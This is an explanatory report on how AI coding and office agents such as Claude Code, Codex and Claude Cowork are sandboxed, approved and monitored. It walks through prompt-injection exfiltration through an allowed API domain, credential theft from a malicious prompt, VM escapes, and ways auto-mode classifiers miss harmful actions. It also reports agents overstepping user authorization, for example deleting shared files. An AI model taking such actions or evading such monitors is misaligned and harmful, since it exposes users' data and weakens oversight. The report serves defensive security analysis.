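| AgentBound | None to the code, but someone must supply a manifest | Docker, and approval of specific files and addresses |
| Brown's prototype | Add small sandboxes and pass each call's rules to them | A modified assistant, a policy for every call and, for remote servers, proof of which program is running |
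| Wassette | Rewrite the server as WebAssembly components | Wassette, and a policy for each component |
| Plain container | None if the server works on Linux | A prepared image and correctly written options |

For most existing servers, containers are the practical choice, and AgentBound's manifest makes them easier to configure. Wassette is more attractive for a new tool that needs little access, because the tool's developer has no old code to convert.

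### Servers that don't know who is calling

These approaches limit what a server can access, but none ensures that the server acts only for authorized users. Some servers check a user's authorization once and then accept any later caller. Huang, Dai and colleagues call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026).

Suppose Ana's accounting extension accepts connections over the network so that two of her assistants can share it.

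1. Ana logs in to her accounting service through the first assistant, and the server keeps the access token.
2. A hostile program that can reach the server asks it for her list of payments.
3. The server doesn't check who sent the request and uses Ana's token.
4. The sandbox allows the connection, because the accounting service is on the approved list.

The attacker never sees the token and doesn't break out of the sandbox. The server is another confused deputy.

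Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They used software to trace the path from each tool call to sensitive operations and look for a check on the caller. When the code was inconclusive, they ran the tool to see whether the call succeeded. They flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. Their tables list another 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the servers they classified, they flagged about 53%.

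The flagged servers fall into overlapping groups. In those tables, 1,279 had tools with no authorization check, 242 had tools that stored and reused an earlier authorization, and 1,639 had tools whose run-time checks were incomplete or relied on shared state. Popular projects did no better. Among classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, only 23, or about 35%, counted as secure.

These figures overstate the danger to a typical desktop user, because the attacker must be able to reach the server. A local server that communicates only through standard input and output receives messages only from the host that started it. Huang and colleagues connected such servers to a proxy for their tests, which let other callers reach them in a way that an ordinary installation might not. They separately examined 87 widely used MCP projects and found eight with authentication problems that could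 let an attacker run commands remotely. That is a much smaller share, though each case could cause severe harm.

If Ana's accounting server used only standard input and output, a container that refused incoming connections would keep other programs from calling it directly. But a server that has to accept connections can't use file or network rules to distinguish Ana's assistant from a stranger. Tighter rules would only reduce what the stranger could obtain. Huang and colleagues make the same point about sandboxes in general, saying that they limit the damage without correcting the faulty authorization.

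To fix this, the server should tie each authorization to a particular caller and check it on every request. Huang and colleagues suggest doing this through a session that begins with MCP's opening handshake, but the July 2026 revision removed that handshake, so developers using the new version would have to attach proof of identity to each request. That proof must be something a hostile program can't copy. The sample code in their paper compares a name supplied by the client with a stored one, and a hostile program could copy the name.

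## Claude Code and Codex: approval prompts and operating-system sandboxes

AgentBound confines extensions one server at a time, whereas the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, mainly confine the commands they run themselves on the developer's computer.

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval for every write, shell command and use of the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. If Ana asked for a script to add up her invoices, Claude Code would read the folder without asking, then ask before creating the script, before running it, and before downloading any library the script needed. Anthropic expected this to work because most of its users were developers, who could read a command and judge the risk.

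### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reported that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Suppose ten of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. One user refuses 70 prompts, including all ten dangerous ones. Another refuses 70 at random and, on average, stops fewer than one of the ten. Both approve 93% of the prompts, so a researcher has to know which commands were dangerous to tell the two users apart.

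Anthropic paid for an experiment that meets this condition. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

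About five in six testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. The experiment can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it but didn't understand it.

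For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory, when Android still listed an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. These users saw the list once per installation, so attention can be low even without dozens of prompts in one sitting.

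Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is loose, because a user may reject a plan for being poor rather than dangerous, but it suggests that people engage more with questions about the work than with questions about a command. Experienced users also seem to supervise differently from new users. They approve actions automatically about twice as often but also interrupt the agent more often, which prevents damage only if they notice the problem in time.

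Many users turn the prompts off. By June 2026, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` allows almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

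OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority allowed every command starting with `python`. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

### What the process sandbox allows

A process sandbox makes it safer to run commands without asking the user. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and bubblewrap, an open-source program for Linux. Inside the sandbox, a command can read files, but it can write only in the workspace (the project folder the user has opened) and can't access the network unless the user permits it.

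These limits also apply to any program that the command starts. Codex uses the same two mechanisms, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that version-control tools, package managers and test runners all inherit the sandbox's limits. If Ana's script depends on a library that an attacker has taken over, the library's code runs under the same limits as the script.

1. The agent runs the project's tests inside the sandbox.
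2. The test program loads the library, and the library starts a shell of its own.
3. The shell tries to add a line to a start-up script in Ana's home folder. The operating system refuses, because the file is outside the workspace.
4. The shell reads one of Ana's login keys and tries to send it to the attacker. The operating system refuses the connection.

An approval prompt at step 1 would have shown Ana only the command that runs the tests.

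The weakness is that the shell could read the key. The blocked network kept the shell from sending it, but a command's output normally goes back to the model, and Anthropic warns that isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model's provider. Once the key is in the conversation, a later call to a tool outside the sandbox could send it elsewhere.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a developer who would have faced 50 prompts faces eight. If the developer behaves like the testers in the experiment, they will be a little more alert for those eight, but even the more alert testers caught only about one dangerous command in six. Most of the sandbox's benefit must therefore come from the limits it places on commands that no longer need a prompt.

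Claude Code can still run a command outside the sandbox. A process with the user's full authority determines whether the limits apply to each command, and an injected instruction or a tired user's approval can lead it to make an exception. Claude Cowork's original virtual machine had no process that could exempt individual commands.

### Extensions outside the sandbox

The built-in sandbox covers only the commands that Claude Code runs. Its file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) operate directly on the user's computer. To isolate these too, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process inside another sandbox.

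| Component | Built-in command sandbox | Boundary around the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside |
| Built-in file tools | Outside | Inside |
| Hooks | Outside | Inside |
| Local MCP servers that Claude Code starts | Outside | Inside |
| Remote MCP servers | On another machine | On another machine |

The gap matters more for a stranger's MCP server than for the file tools, which are Anthropic's own code and follow Claude Code's permission rules. If Ana adds an invoice reader to Claude Code and turns on the built-in sandbox, the invoice reader still has all her ambient authority.

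The outer boundary can be a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime, which is still a research preview, is a separate program that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to any process. By default it blocks network access and nearly all file writes, so the user has to allow whatever Claude Code needs, including connections to Anthropic's servers and writes to the folder that holds Claude Code's settings.

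Everything inside the sandbox then shares those grants. A hostile MCP server could use its access to the settings folder to plant a hook or another server, which would run unsandboxed if Ana later started Claude Code normally. The runtime protects the riskiest files at the top of the project, such as its MCP configuration, but users have to protect the others themselves. On Linux the runtime lists the files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later. If the user's settings file is missing, the runtime starts with its strict defaults instead of stopping, so a normal start doesn't mean the user's own rules are in force.

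Ana could instead wrap only the invoice reader, because the runtime also works on a single MCP server. A separate settings file could block the server's network access while Claude Code kept its connection to Anthropic. This is close to what AgentBound does, without the manifest or the Linux container, but Ana has to work out and write the rules herself.

### Codex's sandbox and approval settings

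Codex separates what a command can do from when the agent must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and its sandbox guide describe three common values for each setting:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` | Codex can inspect files, and needs approval to edit them or run commands |
| Sandbox mode | `workspace-write` | Codex can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace, with the network off |
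| Sandbox mode | `danger-full-access` | No limits on files or network |
| Approval policy | `untrusted` | Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| Approval policy | `on-request` | Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| Approval policy | `never` | Codex never asks, and works within whatever limits apply |

Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control, where the user can undo edits, and `read-only` for other folders. The `never` policy is fairly safe with `read-only`, because Codex can only read files. Combining `never` with `danger-full-access` removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox.

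The ChatGPT desktop app offers similar choices for local work, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide. Asking for approval is always available, while automatic review and full access appear in the menu only after users enable them in the settings.

Even in a writable workspace, Codex keeps the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. `.git` holds the project's version history and can hold scripts that run automatically, and `.codex` can hold Codex's own settings. A command can still write a harmful script elsewhere in the workspace without breaking any rule. If Ana runs that script from her own terminal after the session, it has all her access.

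Codex also has a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, which can limit reading as well as writing. A profile for the invoice job could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "invoices"

[permissions.invoices.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"~/Invoices" = "read"
"~/Reports" = "write"

[permissions.invoices.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.invoices.network.domains]
"supplier.example" = "allow"
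```

The `:minimal` entry covers the system files that common programs need in order to run. Otherwise the profile grants roughly what the job needs.

But the profile applies only to commands. OpenAI's *Permissions* states that MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools "use their own controls". The profile therefore confines Ana's invoice reader if Codex runs it as a script, but not if the same code runs as an MCP server.

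The separate controls for MCP servers mostly govern tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a user can allow or forbid individual tools, choose which ones Codex must ask about first, and select which environment variables to forward to a server. Codex also always asks before calling a tool whose description marks it as destructive, but a malicious developer can leave that mark out. None of these controls stops the server's own code from opening a file, so Codex leaves its users the same gap to close as Claude Code's built-in sandbox does.

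Codex loads a project's own MCP settings only after the user has trusted the project. This order matters because researchers found flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had granted trust.

### A sandbox for Windows

Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work natively on Windows, so users need WSL2 (which runs Linux inside Windows), a container or a virtual machine. In September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox either, so its users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI built one.

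Windows already had several isolation tools, but none suited an agent that runs whatever developer programs it needs. AppContainer, for example, is designed for applications whose access needs are known in advance. OpenAI's first prototype gave commands a special Windows identity that could write only to the workspace and a few other approved folders. It required no administrator rights, but it couldn't reliably block network access. It set environment variables that directed traffic to a dead address, and a program could ignore them and open its own connection.

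The current design creates two extra Windows accounts and runs commands under one of them. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account. An administrator has to approve the setup. OpenAI keeps a fallback version that doesn't need this approval but has weaker network isolation. Codex won't run under policies that the fallback can't enforce.

Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's profile folder, so commands run under the new sandbox accounts would have been unable to open most of Ana's personal files. Developer tools often need files in that folder, so OpenAI's setup program gives up this protection and grants the sandbox accounts permission to read them.

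### Automated approval

Both companies now let a second model answer many of the remaining questions. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, under the name auto mode, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, run without review.
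2. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and calls to MCP servers, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow the action.
3. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly.
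4. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders only those.
5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

OpenAI's version reviews far fewer actions because the sandbox handles most of them first. In a sample that Trębacz and colleagues use to illustrate the design, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it doesn't widen the sandbox.

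This reviewer approves 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approved. As with the users, a high approval rate doesn't show inattention, so the useful tests again involve actions known to be harmful.

Anthropic first tested its classifier on 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent had tried to go further than the user authorized, for example by deleting shared files to clear an obstacle. The classifier missed 17% of them. Among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If an agent attempts five overeager actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

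1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵ = 1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

The expected number of wrongful blocks in 1,000 harmless commands is 1,000 × 0.004 = 4.

Anthropic could have chosen a stricter setting by using the first pass alone, which missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. That would have lowered the chance of missing at least one of five such actions to about 29%, but it would also have blocked about 85 of every 1,000 harmless commands.

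The 61% is only a rough guide because the 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which would put the chance of missing at least one of five actions anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The misses are also unlikely to be independent. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission, so five actions that rest on the same vague request would tend to pass or fail together. Compared with independent misses, this makes it less likely that at least one gets through, but much more likely that all five do.

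Other tests produced very different miss rates. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test of 128 scenarios. The scenarios were based on four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code, and some requests were more specific than others. The rates below can't be ranked because each test used different cases.

| Test | Harmful actions | Share missed |
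|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode, first evaluation | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, auto mode, the experiment with 1,053 testers | The same commands the testers were shown | 11% |
| Anthropic, auto mode, after changes prompted by Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks placed in real coding sessions | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex's automatic review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
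| besthub.dev's account, auto mode | 142 actions judged harmful | 81% |

The last row comes from a second-hand account, and a Claude model first labelled the actions, with some checking by people. It still deserves some weight. The test focused on unclear wording by users, the weakness Anthropic had identified. Its overall rate includes actions that never reached the classifier. Among those that did, the classifier missed 70%.

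Careful reviewers may do better than auto mode, and Anthropic called switching to it "arguably a regression" for people who check every action. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were less careful. They approved 800 commands that auto mode blocked, and blocked only six that auto mode would have allowed.

Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their work could explain part of the gap.

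Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with approval prompts bypassed and no classifier, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. The effect of outside controls is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, although the second setting also restores the sandbox, which may account for part of the drop. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

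By default, auto mode blocks the agent from running code it has copied from an outside repository, a rule that applies to the calendar attack LayerX reported. The classifier would have received only the user's request and the commands, not the text of the invitation. But the request was to "take care of it", and the classifier can mistake such loose wording for permission. Like a human reviewer, it would also miss the Postmark server's blind copy.

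### When the user delivers the attack

Both human and automated approval depend on the user's intentions, which an attacker can influence directly. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an employee was tricked into using a malicious prompt, and Claude Code stole login credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

The employee had no reason to refuse a step in a task they thought they had requested. Anthropic's model-based defences looked for actions that conflicted with the user's wishes, but here the instruction was in the user's own message. Limits on files and the network apply whoever gives the instruction. They can stop the agent from reading the credentials, or from sending them to the attacker by letting it contact only approved addresses. Claude Code's sandbox leaves files readable by default, so for an ordinary command only the network limit would have stopped the theft.

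Anthropic has since designed auto mode to refuse certain actions, including sending secrets outside, even when the user asks for them. This should help against such prompts, but the classifier still has to recognize the action, and a user can switch to another mode.

OpenAI does not allow its own employees to use Codex's full-access mode. Its network policy for them allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Blocking unfamiliar destinations would be safer than asking for approval, because someone who has already been deceived might approve the attacker's address.

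## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine, a shared folder and the move to the cloud

Claude Code's approval prompts are designed for users who can read a shell command. Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office work, such as Ana's invoices, and expected few of its users to be able to do that. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) introduced it in January as a research preview in which the user picks a folder and Claude reads, edits and creates files there. Anthropic wanted a limit that didn't depend on these users judging exceptions, so it put the agent in a virtual machine.

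Anthropic has since changed the design twice. The agent loop in the table is the program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out the tool calls the model outputs.

| | Original design | Second design | Cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In a VM on the user's computer | On the user's computer, outside the VM | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and code from Claude | In the same VM | In the VM | In the same sandbox |
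| Local MCP servers | In the VM | On the user's computer, outside the VM | On the user's computer, through the desktop app |
| What enforces folder limits | The choice of folders shared into the VM | Folder sharing for commands, the desktop app for file tools | The desktop app |
| Where credentials stay | In the computer's keychain, with a limited session token in the VM | The same, with some exceptions for plug-ins | On Anthropic's servers outside the sandbox, which holds only short-lived session tokens |

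### The whole agent in a virtual machine

In the original design, the agent loop, its commands and any local MCP servers ran in one Linux VM. Cowork mounted the folder the user chose and a `.claude` folder. Mounting makes a folder on the real computer appear inside the VM, so when Claude edits a file there, the real file changes.

Suppose Ana shares only her invoice folder, and a hidden instruction in an invoice leads Claude to look for her tax records. According to Anthropic's description of the design, those records aren't in the VM, so Claude can't open them. AgentBound's containers work on the same principle, but Cowork's VM had a separate kernel and enclosed the agent as well as its extensions.

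Ana's passwords and login tokens stayed in the computer's keychain. The VM received a token with narrower rights that worked only for that session. Anthropic could revoke this token without revoking Ana's own login. An attacker who controlled the agent could misuse the session token but would find no long-lived credentials in the VM.

Unlike Claude Code, this design could not exempt individual commands from its limits. Ana could still widen the agent's access by sharing another folder or connecting an online service.

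Everything in the shared folder remained exposed, and damage there could outlast the session. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in a mounted folder or in the agent's memory loads again each time the agent starts. If a malicious invoice led Claude to write such an instruction into a notes file in the shared folder, starting a fresh VM would not remove it.

### Three ways to share a folder

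Cowork can mount a folder in one of three modes, and Ana's two folders need different ones.

| Mode | Invoice folder | Reports folder |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Claude can read the invoices but not change them | Claude can't save the spreadsheet |
| Read-write without deletion | Claude can also alter an invoice | Claude can create and update the spreadsheet but not delete old reports |
| Read-write | Claude can alter or delete invoices | Claude can also delete old reports |

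The invoice folder should be read-only, since the job never requires changing an invoice. Read-write access without deletion suits the reports folder. However, Claude then can't delete its own drafts, and some programs may fail to save, as with AgentBound's single writable file.

Even if a program can't delete `amounts-due.csv`, it can replace every figure in the file if it has write access, which is as bad as deleting it if Ana has no backup. The false bank account number from the earlier example would end up in the spreadsheet in either writable mode.

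The modes apply to whole folders, so if the invoice folder has a payroll folder inside it, Claude can read that too. For a few invoices, Ana could attach the files individually. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, written for the government edition of Claude Desktop, explains that the app places attached files in a read-only folder for that conversation. Attaching files individually is closer to least privilege, but tedious for several hundred invoices.

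Companies can restrict which folders employees share with Cowork, though Anthropic leaves the choice unrestricted by default. In the third-party edition, an administrator can also make a folder read-only. A policy for Ana's job would look like this:

```json
[
  { "path": "~/Invoices", "mode": "ro" },
  { "path": "~/Reports" }
]
```

Anthropic's *Local access* says that the app follows any links before checking a path against this list. It also advises against listing the home folder, even as read-only, because Claude could then read the login keys stored there. Docker's sandboxes for agents have a similar limit. Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies* says that an organization's rules determine which folders a sandbox may mount, but not which files inside them an agent may read or change.

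Cowork also asks the user before it permanently deletes a file. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says this protection doesn't cover computer use, in which Claude operates the screen by clicking and typing. If Ana approves a file manager for computer use, Claude can open or delete files outside the folders she has shared.

### An approved address and a stranger's account

Making the invoice folder read-only doesn't keep its contents secret. Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a leak from a folder of confidential property documents. The user gave Claude a document containing hidden instructions and asked it to analyze the folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never showed an approval prompt.

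PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security problems, carried out the attack against Claude Haiku. In a different scenario, it also got Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, to leak customer records. It reported no success rates. PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

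The VM could contact only a short list of internet domains. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that the list included the domain of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its online services. Cowork needed this domain to reach the model. But the same domain also offers file storage to any customer with a key, and the hidden instructions supplied the attacker's key. Because the upload was going to a listed domain, the filter let it through.

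A request to an online service has a destination, a function it calls and an account it uses. A list of allowed domains restricts only the destination. If a service offers 20 functions to a million customers, allowing its domain permits 20 million combinations of function and account. An agent like Ana's might need only three of those combinations, all on one account.

Anthropic concluded that each entry on such a list is better understood as a "capability grant" covering every function reachable at that domain. It fixed the problem with a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and forwards only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy also blocks a kind of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy has to be on the VM's side because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork session from any other customer, so they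 would accept a request with the attacker's key as valid.

| Request from the VM | Domain list alone | Domain list and token check |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the next step, using the session's token | Allowed | Allowed |
| Upload an invoice to Anthropic, using the attacker's key | Allowed | Blocked |
| Upload an invoice to a site not on the list | Blocked | Blocked |
| Upload an invoice to the attacker's account at another listed service | Allowed | Allowed |

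The last row remains a problem because the token check covers only Anthropic's API. An administrator who adds a file-sharing site to the list also allows uploads to every account on that site, unless something else checks the account. A token check would not have stopped the Postmark server's blind copy either, because the server added the extra recipient to a request that used the customer's own token.

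Anthropic says its model-level defences couldn't have helped in this case because there was nothing anomalous to catch. This is convincing in the case of the employee who pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code, but less so here. The user had asked for an analysis of some property files, and uploading one of them to an unknown account was not part of that request. A reviewer comparing the action with the request might have noticed the mismatch, though it would have been unwise to depend on such a review.

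The leak also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's advice to users to watch for suspicious actions and avoid sharing sensitive files. PromptArmor objected, as Willison had, that non-programmers can't reasonably be asked to recognize signs of prompt injection. The current safety guide still advises against sharing financial documents, so Ana can't follow it and also have Cowork process her invoices.

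### Moving the agent and its extensions out of the VM

In the original design, Cowork stopped working altogether if the VM failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left only commands and the code Claude writes to run in the VM. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that if the VM is unavailable, Claude can still hold a conversation, work with files and fetch web pages, but attempts to run code fail with the message "workspace unavailable".

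Anthropic thinks moving the loop reduces security very little, because the VM still restricts the code that Claude runs. This is largely right for commands. If Claude runs a script to add up Ana's invoices, the script can open only the folders mounted in the VM. In the government edition, Cowork runs such commands without asking, because the VM contains them.

But Claude's file tools now run outside the VM, under an account that can open nearly everything Ana can, so the desktop app has to check every path and refuse those outside her shared folders. A faulty check, like the one that let the Filesystem server follow a link out of its allowed folders, could now expose her login keys. In the original design, the same fault would have exposed only what Cowork had mounted.

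Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM because they were harder to audit inside it, VM updates could break the software libraries they depended on, and some had to interact with other programs on the computer, such as a local database. The change made Cowork consistent with Claude Desktop, which treats a local server like any other program the user decides to install.

This move gave up much more isolation. In the original design, Ana's invoice reader could open only the folders she had shared and contact only the approved domains. Outside the VM it has her ambient authority, so it can read her tax records and send them anywhere. The scripts Claude writes now run under tighter limits than a third-party program that stays on her computer for months.

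Some servers need to reach local programs, which is a good reason to exempt them. A server that works with a database on Ana's computer can't work inside a sealed VM, but one that only reads PDF invoices can. The problem with updates affects more servers, though Anthropic could have reduced it by giving each server a separate container with its own fixed libraries, as AgentBound does. Auditing is a stronger argument for companies, whose security software can't inspect a VM. But auditing records what a server does without preventing it, so a log may show a theft only after the data has gone.

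Keeping isolation as the default and letting users exempt the servers that need local access would have been safer. But Anthropic would have had to maintain two ways of running servers and explain the exemption to people who don't know what an MCP server is. It instead leaves the decision to administrators, who can turn local servers off but can't isolate them, and home users such as Ana have no administrator.

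The network rules in the second design also cover less than a user might assume. In standard Cowork, the list of approved destinations doesn't apply to web search, web fetching or MCP servers. Web fetching can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which should stop a hidden instruction from sending out tax data by adding it to a made-up web address. A local MCP server can contact any address. In the government edition, the list covers web fetching but not web search or connectors.

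That edition keeps the login tokens for ordinary connectors in encrypted storage on the user's computer. It stores sign-ins to servers declared by a plug-in differently, and on Windows and Linux it doesn't encrypt them. Another program running under Ana's account could therefore read such a sign-in from the disk.

### Limits inside and outside the guest

Two security companies published findings about the local VM in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Armadin found that an attacker already running code on a Windows computer could take full control of Cowork's VM and remove its network restrictions. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports Accomplish AI's finding that an agent in a local session on a Mac could leave the VM and read or change files outside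 the connected folder.

Anthropic told Armadin within four days that its report didn't qualify as a vulnerability, because the attacker already needed to be running code on the computer. This is a fair answer for Ana's files, since a program running under her account could read them without Cowork. But it doesn't address Armadin's concern that security software has trouble monitoring VMs on office computers, where an intruder could be harder to find.

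Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative" without issuing a fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), it did so because the flaw lay in Linux, not in Cowork, so adopting the Linux repair would solve it. The repair would close that flaw, but it wouldn't change the way Cowork shared files with the VM, which was the researchers' larger objection.

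By their account, Cowork shared the Mac's entire disk with the VM, and the operating system inside the VM (the guest) let the agent see only the connected folders. Cowork could instead share only those folders with the VM. Ana would notice no difference as long as the guest worked properly. If an attacker took control of the guest, sharing the entire disk would expose everything her account can open, while sharing only the connected folders would limit the exposure to the invoice and reports folders, which the agent could already use.

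Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the shared disk read-only. Read-only sharing would protect Ana's files from damage but wouldn't keep her login keys secret. The researchers argued that similar flaws turn up in Linux regularly, so a design that depends on the guest's security will always need another repair. Their recommendation seems right even if they overstate how often this will happen, because sharing fewer folders also limits the harm from undiscovered mistakes.

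Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for Cowork's VM, some inside the guest and some outside it, and says that two of them would still hold if an attacker took full control of the guest. It also says that nothing on the computer outside the mounted folders is visible in the VM. If Accomplish AI's description is correct, this was true for an ordinary program in the VM but not once the guest's own controls failed.

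Anthropic concluded from its earlier incidents that well-tested components such as hypervisors had held, while its own additions around them had failed. Accomplish AI's finding only partly fits this pattern. It involved a flaw in Linux, one of the most widely tested systems, but Anthropic's decision about what to share determined how much that flaw could expose.

### Activity that security software can't see

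Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's VM appears to this software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. The software can monitor a script that searches a shared folder if the script runs directly on Ana's computer, but not if it runs in the VM.

Anthropic's partial remedy is to let administrators export logs of what Cowork has done, though it concedes that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. Cowork's logs can record that Claude ran a script, but EDR software might also show that the script started a second program and which files that program opened.

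Records of Cowork activity have improved during the year. The June version of the architecture guide said that this activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use of Claude. By October, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* stated that the Compliance API did capture it. EDR software still can't monitor activity inside the VM, and it can observe even less of a cloud session, where the agent's code runs on another company's servers.

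### Cloud sessions and the desktop broker

Running Cowork in the cloud was optional at first. Thurrott's *Claude Cowork is Now Available on Mobile and Web for Max Subscribers* reported that users could start tasks from a phone or browser and Claude would keep working while the desktop app was offline. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans run only in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says the company removed the setting for running tasks only on the user's computer, though users can still finish tasks they had already started there. Organizations with existing desktop installations can keep using local sessions.

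The sandbox in a cloud session has no direct connection to the user's disk. Ana's invoice job would run as follows:

1. Anthropic creates a temporary sandbox for the session, and the agent loop starts inside it.
2. The agent needs an invoice and sends a request, through Anthropic's servers, to the Claude Desktop app on Ana's computer.
3. The app checks that the invoice is in a folder she has connected and that her permissions allow the action.
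4. The app provides a copy of that file, and code in the sandbox extracts the amount due.
5. Once the agent has finished the spreadsheet, it asks the app to save it in the reports folder, and the app makes the same checks.
6. Anthropic destroys the sandbox at the end of the session. It deletes the copied invoices when Ana deletes the session, subject to its retention rules.

The agent can reach Ana's disk only through the desktop app. Someone who took over the whole sandbox would still have to request each file from the app, so the folder limit no longer depends on the sandbox it restricts. This meets Accomplish AI's objection for cloud sessions, provided the app checks paths correctly. But the app can't distinguish a request for a permitted invoice made on Ana's behalf from one made for an attacker.

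The network limit has also moved to a proxy outside the sandbox. All traffic leaving the sandbox has to pass through this proxy, and code in the sandbox can't reconfigure or avoid it. The sandbox can't reach Ana's home network or her employer's internal systems. It holds only tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic's servers keep the tokens for connected services outside the sandbox and make the calls to those services themselves.

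An attacker can still use the access Ana has granted. If she has connected her email, a hidden instruction might lead Claude to send an invoice to someone, wherever the sandbox runs. Anthropic's safety guide says isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

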